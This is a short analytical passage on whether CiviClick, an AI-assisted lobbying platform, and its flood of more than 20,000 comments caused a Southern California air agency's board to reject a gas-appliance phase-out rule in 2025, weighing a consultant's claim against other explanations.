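The consultant Matt Klink ran a campaign against a clean-air rule in Southern California that would have phased out gas water heaters and furnaces. In 2025 the regional air agency's board rejected the rule by 7 votes to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, an AI-assisted lobbying platform. Wilkins reported in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that Klink, in a sponsored interview, said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". Agency staff also thought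 the emails had influenced the board, and their view is stronger evidence because they had no commercial interest in saying so. But the gas industry had been fighting the agency in court since December 2024, and that could also explain the vote. Klink's claim can be true only if at least one member would have voted for the rule without the emails, which could be checked against members' statements from before the campaign.
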